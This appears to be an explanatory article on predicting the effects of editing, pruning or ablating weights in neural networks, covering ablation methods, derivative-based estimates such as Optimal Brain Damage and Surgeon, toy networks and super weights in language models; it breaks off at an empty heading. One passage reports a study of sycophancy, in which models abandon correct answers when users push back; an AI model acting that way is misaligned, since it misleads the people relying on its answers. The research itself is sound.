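# Predicting the effects of editing or ablating individual weights in neural networks

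## What it means to change a weight and to predict the result

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on learned numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically through many small adjustments, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can change one, or set ten thousand to zero, and the network will still run. Predicting what the altered network will do is much harder. This difficulty matters to people who want to make a network smaller, remove something it has learned, repair a fault or work out which part does what.

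### Weights, neurons and layers

A neuron, the smallest working unit of a network, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the products (usually with a learned constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a neuron that uses ReLU, with weights 2 and −1 and no bias. If it receives 3 and 4, the sum is 2 and so is the output. If it receives 3 and 8, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. The output is called the neuron's activation, and it varies with the input while the weights stay the same. Editing a weight is awkward because the effect also depends on the input. Changing the first weight from 2 to 2.1 raises the output for the first pair of numbers to 2.3 but leaves the output for the second pair at 0, because that sum is still negative.

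A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side, and the outputs of one layer feed the next. Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, which the network updates from layer to layer. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared communication channel. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, read from the stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLPs are layers of neurons that work on one token at a time. Because all of these parts add to the same stream, each can influence any later part, even many layers away.

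*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives the dimensions of a small transformer with the same design as GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. It has twelve layers, a stream 768 numbers wide, and 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward block. Each neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. The input weights determine when the neuron responds, and the output weights determine what it then adds to the stream. The activation scales that whole addition, so editing an output weight has no effect on a token for which the neuron's activation is zero.

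Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. Each training step computes the loss on some examples and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Oskin's model took 272,687 steps. No step assigns a job to a particular weight, so researchers who want to know what a part does have to find out after training. They often work with components, which are groups of weights treated as one unit, such as a neuron, an attention head or a convolutional filter (a small pattern detector in an image network).

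### Changing the weights and changing one run

An edit to the weights is permanent and affects every later input. Researchers can instead leave the weights alone and overwrite an activation while the network runs on one input. In activation patching, the new value comes from a run on a different input. Researchers use both kinds of experiment as evidence that a component matters, but the two are not interchangeable.

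*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that ablating a component and patching it are not equivalent, using a simplified network in which components add their contributions together. Ablating a component removes its whole contribution on that input, while patching it shifts the output by the difference between its contributions on two inputs. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the contributions of two components sum to more than zero. On input A each contributes 3, so the answer is yes. On input B each contributes −1, so the answer is no. Copying either component's contribution from A into the run on B raises the sum to 2 and flips the answer, which makes that component look decisive. Ablating either component instead leaves a sum of −1 on B and 3 on A, so neither answer changes and the same component looks dispensable.

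Changing activations and changing weights are equivalent in one case. Setting a neuron's activation to zero in every run gives exactly the same results as setting all its output weights to zero, so the first can be used to test the second. The direct contribution that the neuron stops making is then known exactly, but the downstream effects are harder to predict because later components receive different inputs and compute different outputs.

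### What takes the place of a removed part

A transformer has no value that means "this part is absent", so ablating a part requires replacing its value with another. There are four usual choices.

- Zero ablation puts in zero.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average value over many inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in the value from another input, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation puts in whichever constant does the least damage.

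The last comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They find the constant by adjusting an initial value, usually the mean, to lower the loss, which here measures how much the ablated model's outputs differ from the intact model's.

If a neuron's activation averages 10 and always lies between 9 and 11, zero ablation moves it by about 10, far outside the range that later layers received in training, while mean ablation moves it by at most 1. Both remove the same information, which is where in that range the activation fell. Li and Janson call this loss of information deletion. They call the other source of damage spoofing, in which the replacement value makes later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or unlike any training input. Optimal ablation keeps damage from spoofing as low as possible for a replacement that ignores the input. A random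 replacement can't do better, because its average damage is an average over the damage from individual constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

The choice of replacement value can make a large difference in practice. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on prompts where the model must choose the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. They attribute the rest of the damage under those three methods to spoofing.

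The choice of replacement value can also matter a great deal for one question about a set of components and hardly at all for another. When Oskin replaced the few components that carry a given prediction, the prediction changed in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. When he kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, but in 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model writes at a given position pushes against the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing everything else removes that opposition too, which makes the remaining components look better able to produce the prediction on their own than they are.

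Li and Subramani measured how far accuracy fell on six tasks in five models. The falls under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for sets of heads and blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for sets of single neurons. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block of GPT-2 small was the most important group for recalling facts under either method, though the size of the effect depended on the method. So the order of importance seems to depend less on the method than the size of the effects does. But the order can change too. Li and Janson used as a reference a method that replaces each value with the one from a nearly identical prompt with different names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

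The right replacement depends on the question. There is good reason to prefer the optimal constant when measuring how much a model relies on a component. Someone about to set weights to zero, however, needs to know the effect of zero, including any spoofing, because the edited network will have those zeros. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) take this second view in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They note that ablation does not truly remove a part, and they try to predict the change that the unusual values cause. Mean and optimal ablation can also be made permanent, since fixing a neuron at a constant is equivalent to zeroing its output weights and adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. Resampling cannot be a permanent edit because the replacement value differs from run to run.

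### The prediction problem

Write θ for the list of weights, f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x, and δ for a list of changes, one for each weight and mostly zeros. The effect of the edit on that output is

f(x; θ + δ) − f(x; θ).

To ablate a set of weights, we set δ to minus the weight for each member of the set and to zero elsewhere. The effect on the loss has the same form, with the average loss over a dataset in place of f. An edit can change f without changing the average loss, for example if it lowers the loss on half the data and raises it equally on the other half.

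We can measure the effect of one edit on one input by running the network before and after the edit and subtracting the outputs. The hard problem is to predict the effect without running the edited network, for any input and any set of weights that someone might change. Shah and colleagues state a version of this problem for a single input. They ask for a simple function that estimates the output from a mask, a list of ones and zeros marking whether each component is kept or removed. A component may be as small as one weight. With N components there are 2^N masks, too many to test individually once N reaches a few dozen.

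Recent work on "weight-space programming", in which one AI model edits the weights of another, still relied more on testing edits than on predicting their effects. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to repeat itself until it reached its output limit. Changing 0.016% of the weights raised the model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Barry (2026) examined the logs in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* By comparing looping and productive texts, Astra had taken about 15 minutes to find a direction in the model's residual stream associated with looping. It then spent about eight hours finding out by trial and error which output weights to change and by how much. The choice of direction mattered, since pushing along it raised accuracy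 on practice problems from about 9% to 55%, while pushing along a random direction raised it to only 12.5%.

The size of an edit is also a poor predictor of its effect. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a limit of 50 test requests per search. Three searches on the same model all ended up editing the same weight matrix. One changed 1,023 values and gained 29.45 percentage points on MATH-500, another changed 1,037,572 and gained 5.00, and the third changed 1,981,083 and gained 27.30. The smallest edit, made for mathematics, also raised the score on an instruction-following test by 12.18 points and left the scientific coding score unchanged.

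When AI agents cannot run the network, or can run it only a limited number of times, their performance depends heavily on the task. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) scores agents from 0 to 1 and marks them down for damage to unrelated abilities. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 at reading what networks do from their weights alone, and 0.571 on the repair tasks it attempted. Agents did worse at telling impossible edits from difficult ones, where three Claude models scored about 0.49, roughly what guessing would give. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) offers a likely reason. Given every weight of small image networks as text, Claude Opus 5.5 did accurate arithmetic on individual layers, but Ahmed found no sign that it traced the computation from input to output, which is necessary to predict the effect of an edit.

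### Three small networks

The obstacles appear even in networks small enough to work out by hand. In the three examples below, each letter is a weight, the input is x = 1, and removing a weight means setting it to zero. The constant 1 in the first two formulas stays fixed.

- BACKUP computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v), with u = v = 1.
- CANCELLATION computes y = 1 + a + b, with a = 5 and b = −5.
- CHAIN computes y = pqr, with p = 2, q = 1 and r = 0.5.

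| Network | Output when intact | After removing one weight | After removing two | After removing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | 1 | without u: 1; without v: 1 | 0 | – |
| CANCELLATION | 1 | without a: −4; without b: 6 | 1 | – |
| CHAIN | 1 | without p, q or r: 0 | any pair: 0 | 0 |

All three networks give the same output when intact. In BACKUP, either weight is enough to keep the ReLU neuron inactive, so each looks unnecessary when tested alone, but removing both takes the output to 0. In CANCELLATION, removing either weight changes the output by 5, the largest shift in the table, but removing both leaves it unchanged. In CHAIN, every weight is essential. Removing any one of the three lowers the output by 1, and removing the others as well has no further effect.

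The table holds only for x = 1. Suppose that u and v in BACKUP multiply the input, so that y = 1 − ReLU(1 − ux − vx). Removing u doesn't change the output at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 it reduces the output from 1 to 0.5.

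## Estimating a weight's effect from derivatives

Measuring the effect of removing each weight in an 8-billion-weight model would take 8 billion runs over the same data. Estimating the effects from derivatives is faster, because backpropagation, the procedure used to compute derivatives in training, finds how steeply the loss changes with every weight in one backward pass through the network. Since the 1980s, researchers have used these slopes, and often the curvature too, to estimate what deleting a weight would do. Most of them wanted to prune networks, which means deleting as many weights as possible with little harm to performance.

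### The Taylor expansion

Suppose that an edit δ happens gradually. The weights are θ + tδ, and t rises from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full edit). The loss L then depends on the single number t, so ordinary calculus applies. At the start the loss changes at the rate gᵀδ, where g is the gradient. This is each weight's slope times that weight's change, added up over all the weights. The rate itself changes at the rate δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, a table whose entry Hᵢⱼ records how much the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. Taylor's theorem combines them:

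L(θ + δ) − L(θ) = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + R.

The remainder R collects everything of third order and above. Written out, the quadratic term is

½ Σ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where the sum with the ½ runs over single weights and the other runs over pairs. An estimate that stops at the gradient therefore treats the effect of a set as the sum of its members' effects. Interactions come in only with the off-diagonal entries of H.

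The estimate gets worse as the edit gets larger. *BARQ* (2026), a paper on quantization (storing weights with fewer digits), bounds the estimate's error R by |R| ≤ (L₃/6)‖δ‖³, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the edit and L₃ limits the size of the third derivatives between the original and edited weights. Halving an edit cuts the bound to an eighth, but an ablation can't be made smaller because it always changes a weight by its full value.

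### Size, slope and their product

The easiest score to compute is the weight's size, which needs no data and assumes that small weights do little. The slope alone gives the response per unit of change in the weight but leaves out the weight's distance from zero. Both scores are misleading in CHAIN (y = pqr, with p = 2, q = 1 and r = 0.5). Setting any one of its three weights to zero changes the output from 1 to 0, so they matter equally, but ranking them by size gives the order p, q, r. Ranking them by slope gives the reverse order, because each slope is the product of the other two weights: qr = 0.5 for p, pr = 1 for q and pq = 2 for r.

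Multiplying the slope by the weight fixes this, giving 1 for all three weights. Removing a weight changes it by minus its own value, so the predicted change in the output is −1. This is exact because the output is a linear function of any one weight while the others stay fixed. The same method predicts a fall of 2 for removing two weights and 3 for removing all three, but the output falls by only 1 in both cases.

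Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, study this product as a score in its own right, though they note that it appears in older pruning work. They define

WAGᵢ = −θᵢgᵢ,

which is the first-order estimate of how much the loss rises when weight i goes to zero. Their theorem concerns proportional changes. If every weight θᵢ becomes θᵢ(1 + εᵢ), and the εᵢ are small, the loss changes by

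−Σ εᵢWAGᵢ, plus an error of order ‖ε‖².

The proof is to substitute each weight's change, εᵢθᵢ, into gᵀδ, which gives the sum. So if a weight has a score of 0.2, raising the weight by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.002. A further theorem shows that, for a given overall size ‖ε‖, the loss rises most, to first order, when each weight changes by a percentage proportional to minus its score.

Measuring changes in percentages makes the score independent of how training divided the scale among the weights. For example, doubling p in CHAIN and halving r changes both weights' sizes and slopes, but the output and each weight's product of size and slope stay the same. However, the theorem covers only small changes, and deleting a weight is a change of −100%. The theorem can't by itself explain why Datta and colleagues found that masking a few thousand of the most extreme-scoring weights makes language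 models collapse.

It is safer to use the score to choose weights and then measure the effect of removing them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). They averaged the score over 512 examples in which the model gave up a correct answer because a user disagreed or expressed doubt. A high average meant that removing the weight should make such responses less likely. They also averaged the score's absolute value over ordinary questions and instructions, and left the weights with the highest averages unchanged. Then they zeroed 1,000 weights in each model, about one in ten million.

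The edited models gave in to users less often, including on a dataset not used in the selection, and their general abilities changed little. They also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. A derivative of the loss reflects only the data used to compute that loss, and neither set of examples contained such corrections, so the scores could not predict this change.

### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

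Training lowers the loss until the gradient is close to zero, and at that point curvature becomes the leading term. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), built their score on this. They assumed that training had converged, so that g = 0, and dropped everything beyond the quadratic term. They also ignored every off-diagonal entry of the Hessian, which for their network of about 2,600 weights would have had some 6.5 million entries. The diagonal alone costs about as much to compute as the gradient. This leaves a score they called saliency:

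sᵢ = ½ Hᵢᵢθᵢ².

The predicted rise in loss from deleting a set of weights is the sum of the rises predicted for deleting each weight alone. If the loss has the same curvature with respect to every weight, ranking weights by this prediction is the same as ranking them by magnitude.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion raised the loss too much to plot on the same graph. The predicted rise agreed well with the measured one until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. They attributed the later disagreement to the off-diagonal entries, which matter more as more weights are deleted, and to the higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are deleted.

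Even an accurate forecast of the loss can mislead about behaviour. Cutting a whole layer out of an earlier digit-recognition network raised its squared error tenfold on the training data and by half on new digits, yet the network misclassified fewer of the new digits.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), kept the full Hessian because they found large off-diagonal entries in every problem they examined. Le Cun and colleagues had estimated how much deleting a weight raises the error if the other weights stay fixed. Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes the weight and adjusts all the others to keep that increase as small as possible.

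In symbols, the task is to minimise ½ δᵀHδ while requiring δᵢ = −θᵢ. The standard technique, a Lagrange multiplier, adds λ(δᵢ + θᵢ) to the quantity being minimised and sets its derivatives to zero. This gives Hδ = −λeᵢ, where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Solving for δ, and choosing λ so that weight i lands on zero, gives

δ = −(θᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) H⁻¹eᵢ and sᵢ = θᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ).

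The formula for δ gives how far every weight should move, and sᵢ is the predicted rise in loss after all of those moves. If H is diagonal, only weight i moves and sᵢ is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage.

Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a network of nine weights that computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They trained the network from several starting points and had each method choose one weight to delete. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon always chose a weight that the network could do without. In the example they describe in detail, deleting the weight chosen by size or by Optimal Brain Damage left a network that could not compute XOR even after retraining. On the MONK's problems, three small logic benchmarks, Optimal Brain Surgeon matched the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39 weights while keeping only 14, 15 and 4.

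sᵢ from Optimal Brain Surgeon is the wrong estimate for a plain ablation, though, because it assumes that the other weights will be adjusted to compensate. If the other weights stay fixed, the estimated change in loss from zeroing a weight is ½ Hᵢᵢθᵢ², plus the gradient term if the gradient isn't zero.

### The estimates in the three small networks

The loss for BACKUP, CANCELLATION and CHAIN is (y − 1)². All three give y = 1 when intact, so their loss and its gradient are zero. The table compares the true rise in loss from a plain ablation with each estimate of it.

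| Weights removed | True rise | Gradient × weight | Diagonal Hessian | Full Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP: u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BACKUP: u and v | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CANCELLATION: a | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| CANCELLATION: a and b | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| CHAIN: p | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CHAIN: p and q | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| CHAIN: p, q and r | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

CANCELLATION, with a = 5 and b = −5, is the best case for the full Hessian because the loss, (a + b)², is quadratic, which makes the second-order estimate exact. Every entry of H is 2. Removing either weight alone raises the loss by ½ × 2 × 25 = 25, and the diagonal estimate adds the two increases to get 50 for removing both. The full Hessian also includes the off-diagonal term, 2 × (−5) × 5 = −50, which brings the total to the correct answer, 0.

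Optimal Brain Surgeon needs the inverse of H, but this H has no inverse because its two rows are identical. Hassibi and Stork handle such cases by adding a small constant α, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, to the diagonal. Deleting a then raises b by 10/(2 + α), from −5 to almost exactly 0, and the predicted increase in loss is about 25α, which is close to zero. The prediction is right, since y is still about 1. But deleting a without adjusting b gives a loss of 25.

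In CHAIN, including the interactions makes the estimate worse. Near the intact weights, removing p and removing q each appear to lower the output by 1, so the quadratic model predicts a total fall of 2, which is squared to give 4. Removing p alone already brings the output to 0, but the terms that capture this are of third and fourth order. Optimal Brain Surgeon is wrong here even when only one weight is deleted. It raises q to 1.2 and r to 0.9 to compensate for deleting p, and predicts an increase in loss close to zero. No values of q and r can compensate when p is 0, so the true increase is 1.

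In BACKUP, the sum inside the ReLU, 1 − u − v, starts at −1, where the function is flat. Derivatives of every order with respect to u and v are therefore zero, and adding more terms to the expansion would not help. Removing u brings the sum to exactly 0, at the corner of the ReLU. Most software sets the slope there to zero, so recalculating the derivatives still gives an estimate of zero for the effect of removing v, when removing it actually takes the output from 1 to 0.

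### Where the estimates break

Real networks show the same failures, starting with steps that are too large. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning, points out that quadratic methods assume a small change and a Hessian that stays constant along it. In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020), Laurent, Ballas and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter. They removed more than 95% of the weights from three image networks in up to 140 rounds, recalculating the scores after each round. More rounds drastically reduced the damage. When they used Optimal Brain Damage to remove all those weights in one round, the loss diverged in all five trials unless they penalised large steps.

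Pruning in rounds creates another problem, because after the first round the network is no longer at a minimum, so the gradient is no longer near zero. Laurent and colleagues found that keeping the gradient term improves the results. On a small digit network pruned over 140 rounds, the smallest rise in loss was 2.02 when they chose weights by size, 1.83 with Optimal Brain Damage, 1.17 with gradient times weight, and 1.05 when they added diagonal curvature to that product. On VGG11, all three methods that use derivatives ended between 0.86 and 0.90. On both networks, gradient times weight did nearly as well as the version with curvature, which takes more compute.

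Datta and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for language models. They used each of several scores to choose which weights of LLaMA3.2-3B to keep at full precision, then compared average results on coding tests. The average was 35.2% with Weight-Adjusted Gradients, 34.8% with the saliency from Optimal Brain Surgeon, and 29.7% with weight size.

Gradients also matter in quantization. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) shows that as some of a layer's weights are rounded, the accumulated deviation makes the gradients of the remaining weights too large to ignore. *VisionMX* (2026) adds that pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a zero gradient, even before any editing.

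A step that changes only a few weights can also be unsafe. Shapira and colleagues explain that the loss can curve sharply along exactly those weights.

Saturation, the flatness that makes every derivative uninformative in BACKUP, also affects whole models. When a language model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9999, the loss is almost flat around the current weights, and both slope and curvature are tiny. Estimates based on them can therefore predict almost no effect from an edit large enough to reverse the answer. *VisionMX* notes that an edit can also invalidate the local estimate altogether by moving a neuron across the corner of its activation function.

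Averaging creates a subtler problem because rises in the loss on some examples can cancel falls on others. Training tends to cause this cancellation, since it continues until the average gradient is small. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, therefore took the absolute value of the estimated effect on each example before averaging. If the effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, this average is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. It measures how much the removal disturbs individual examples, but it no longer shows whether the average loss will rise or fall.

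A later version of the method squares the first-order estimate. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, compared such scores with the measured effect of removing convolutional filters from large image networks and found rank correlations above 0.93. For a filter with many weights, squaring each weight's estimate before adding worked better than adding the estimates first, which gave very low correlations for large groups because the average gradients were close to zero. But a sum of squares cannot reflect two weights cancelling each other, so it would give a wrong estimate for any pair like a and b in CANCELLATION.

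Laurent and colleagues also found that the loss right after pruning was a poor predictor of the final error after further training, with rank correlations of 0.67, 0.27 and 0.20 in the three networks. An estimate that accurately predicts the immediate effect of an edit may therefore not predict how well the network performs after retraining.

### Approximating curvature in large models

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion billion entries, too many to store. Finding the quadratic term for one edit doesn't require the whole matrix, but running the edited network usually takes less computation. To compare many possible edits, researchers need a smaller substitute for the Hessian. *OPTIMA* (2025) describes two lines of work, one that applies Optimal Brain Surgeon to each layer separately and one that follows Optimal Brain Damage in estimating the effect on the whole network.

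The layer-by-layer methods replace the loss with the error in one layer's output. *OBS-Diff* (2025), which prunes image generators, gives the resulting Hessian as 2XXᵀ, where X holds the layer's inputs on a sample of data. Every row of the weight matrix can share this Hessian, which has a manageable 17 million or so entries for a layer with 4,096 inputs. The output error is exactly quadratic in the layer's weights, so its second-order expansion has no remainder. The methods are still approximate because they assume that a small error in one layer leads to a small error in the network's final output.

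Inverting even this small Hessian again after each deletion takes a lot of computation. SparseGPT, a widely used method, avoids this by working through the columns in a fixed order from left to right, choosing weights to remove and adjusting the remaining ones. *ROSE* (2026) keeps this scheme but changes the column order.

Wanda, described in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2024), is simpler still. It scores each weight by its size times the size of the activation it multiplies, and makes no adjustments afterwards. The diagonal entry of 2XXᵀ for input j is 2Σxⱼ², so Optimal Brain Damage gives a weight θⱼ the saliency θⱼ²Σxⱼ². This is the square of Wanda's score if an activation's size is the root of its summed squares.

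In *The LLM Surgeon*, van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues (2023) argue that layer-by-layer methods give an inaccurate picture of the final loss because they ignore the gradients that connect each layer to that loss. Their own method uses the Fisher matrix, which needs only first derivatives. For each pair of weights, this matrix averages the product of their gradients over many examples. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues ignore interactions between layers and approximate each layer's part of the matrix by combining two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. This let them remove 20–30% of the rows and columns of the weight matrices in several language models with little drop in performance. They adjust the remaining weights jointly but score each row or column separately, because there are too many combinations to score.

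Other recent methods mix or adapt these ideas:

- *MOONSHOT* (2026) combines the error in a layer's output with a Fisher estimate of the training loss.
- *Align, Then Correct* (2026) starts from the curvature with respect to a layer's outputs, which is much smaller than the weight Hessian but differs for every token, and replaces it with a Fisher average over sample data.
- *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) applies the formulas of Optimal Brain Surgeon to a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions.

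*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) directly tests whether approximate curvature provides information beyond the size of the error in the activations. The experiment held the error's size fixed and varied only its direction. Errors in directions with higher estimated curvature generally changed the model's output probabilities more, even though the estimate used one shared table per layer and ignored interactions between tokens and between layers.

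*CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption of a zero training-loss gradient by using the KL divergence instead, which measures how far the edited model's output probabilities are from the original's. This divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so its gradient at the original weights is exactly zero, regardless of how training ended. The diagonal of its Hessian gives the risk of removing each component alone. The off-diagonal entries show which removals have effects that reinforce each other and which have effects that partly cancel.

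To estimate these entries, Gong and colleagues ablate each component once, record how the outputs change, and compare the recorded changes in pairs. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, this took 768 ablations instead of the 294,528 needed to test every pair. When they removed 30% of the model, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 6.4 to 21.6, compared with 26.6 for the best competing method.

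The method uses real ablations, so it can detect the effect of a large step that a derivative would miss. It would handle CANCELLATION correctly, since removing a and removing b shift the output in opposite directions. It would still fail on BACKUP, where removing either weight alone doesn't change the output, so there are no effects to compare.

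## Single weights and small sets whose removal breaks a language model

Deleting thousands of weights from a large language model usually does little harm, but in some models removing one particular weight severely damages the model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights, and the model began to produce gibberish. They call such weights super weights and found at most six in any model they examined.

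### One weight against 7,000

To test whether removing other large weights would also break the model, Yu and colleagues removed the 7,000 largest weights other than the super weight, including some that were larger than it.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
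| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 | 7.57 |

Yu and colleagues describe the rise in perplexity as three orders of magnitude, though on WikiText-2 it rose about 214-fold. Most of the seven tests are multiple choice, so guessing would score about 29% on average. Guessing almost never works on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, and accuracy there fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Removing the 7,000 other weights caused only a small drop on Lambada, from 73.5% to 69.9%.

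### From the weight to the next word

Each feed-forward block in Llama-7B has three weight matrices. The gate and up projections each turn a token's 4,096 numbers in the residual stream into 11,008 numbers. The block applies a fixed function to the gate projection's output, then multiplies the result entry by entry with the up projection's output. The down projection turns the product back into 4,096 numbers, which the block adds to the residual stream.

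The super weight is in the down projection of layer 2, at row 3968 and column 7003. It multiplies entry 7003 of the long list, and the product is added to position 3968 of the stream. Normally an output of the down projection is a sum of 11,008 small products, but here both the entry and the weight are far larger than usual, so their product makes up nearly the whole sum. Yu and colleagues call the resulting number a super activation. Later layers add their own results to the stream without cancelling the super activation, so it keeps the same size and position through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt. Zeroing the super weight shrinks the super activation by 75%.

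The super weight lowers the output probability of very common tokens. Over 500 prompts, removing it made "the" about twice as likely, a full stop about five times as likely and a comma about ten times as likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, the most likely next token was "the", at 9.0%.

To test whether the super activation explains all the damage, Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight but restored the activation in the layer where it first appears. Restoring it raised average accuracy from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the lost accuracy. Perplexity on WikiText-2 was still 721, and accuracy on Lambada was only 12.8%. Zeroing the super weight also causes smaller changes at position 3968 for all the other tokens, and restoring one activation doesn't undo them.

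Another experiment multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3. In each model, some factor above 1 slightly improved average accuracy, though not accuracy on every test. For example, Llama-7B gained 1.1 points on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can identify the noun a pronoun refers to, while Mistral-7B lost 0.5 points on a set of science questions. Accuracy changes little around the trained value but collapses when the weight is near zero, so the slope at the trained value would give little warning of the collapse.

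### Finding super weights

Yu and colleagues find a candidate weight with a single forward pass, recording the largest input and the largest output of the down projection in every layer. In Llama-7B, both spike in layer 2. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. Yu and colleagues then set the weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have shrunk.

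Most of the models had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had six. Super weights are usually in early layers, although one of the four in OLMo-7B is in layer 24. OLMo-7B's four super weights all write to the same position in the residual stream, as do all three in Llama-30B. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions did not change where the super weights were.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested whether the spikes depend on the text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 passages. The researchers also zeroed known super weights in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in every one. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised it from 13 to 47,951.

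Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they could find in the down projections of five other models, without effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that size is a poor way to find them. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose removal was harmless, were larger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83).

### Super experts

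Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts whose outputs create very large activations in the residual stream. Three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B do this, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3.

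Skipping these three experts whenever the router chose them raised perplexity from 8.7 to 59.9. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. Skipping three random experts, whether from anywhere in the model or from the same layers, changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 points. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the intact model solved 80% and 73% of the problems in two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, while the damaged model solved none. On another mathematics test, the damaged model repeated itself in nearly every answer until it reached the length limit.

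Su and colleagues trace the damage to attention. A head's attention across the available tokens must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is useful. In many models this attention goes to the first token, which carries little meaning and acts as an "attention sink". In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gives the three super experts exceptionally high scores on the first token. Their outputs give that token its large activation, which causes later heads to attend to it. Removing the three experts eliminates the large activations and reduces attention to the first token by about 90%. That attention shifts to other tokens, so the heads bring in information they would otherwise have mostly left out.

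The apparent damage depends heavily on the measure. Removing 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1 raised perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, which might seem mild, but the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 79% to zero. In Subramanian and colleagues' test of OLMo-7B, by contrast, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Each science question has four fixed answers, and the test takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that can no longer write may still score fairly well.

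### Critical neurons

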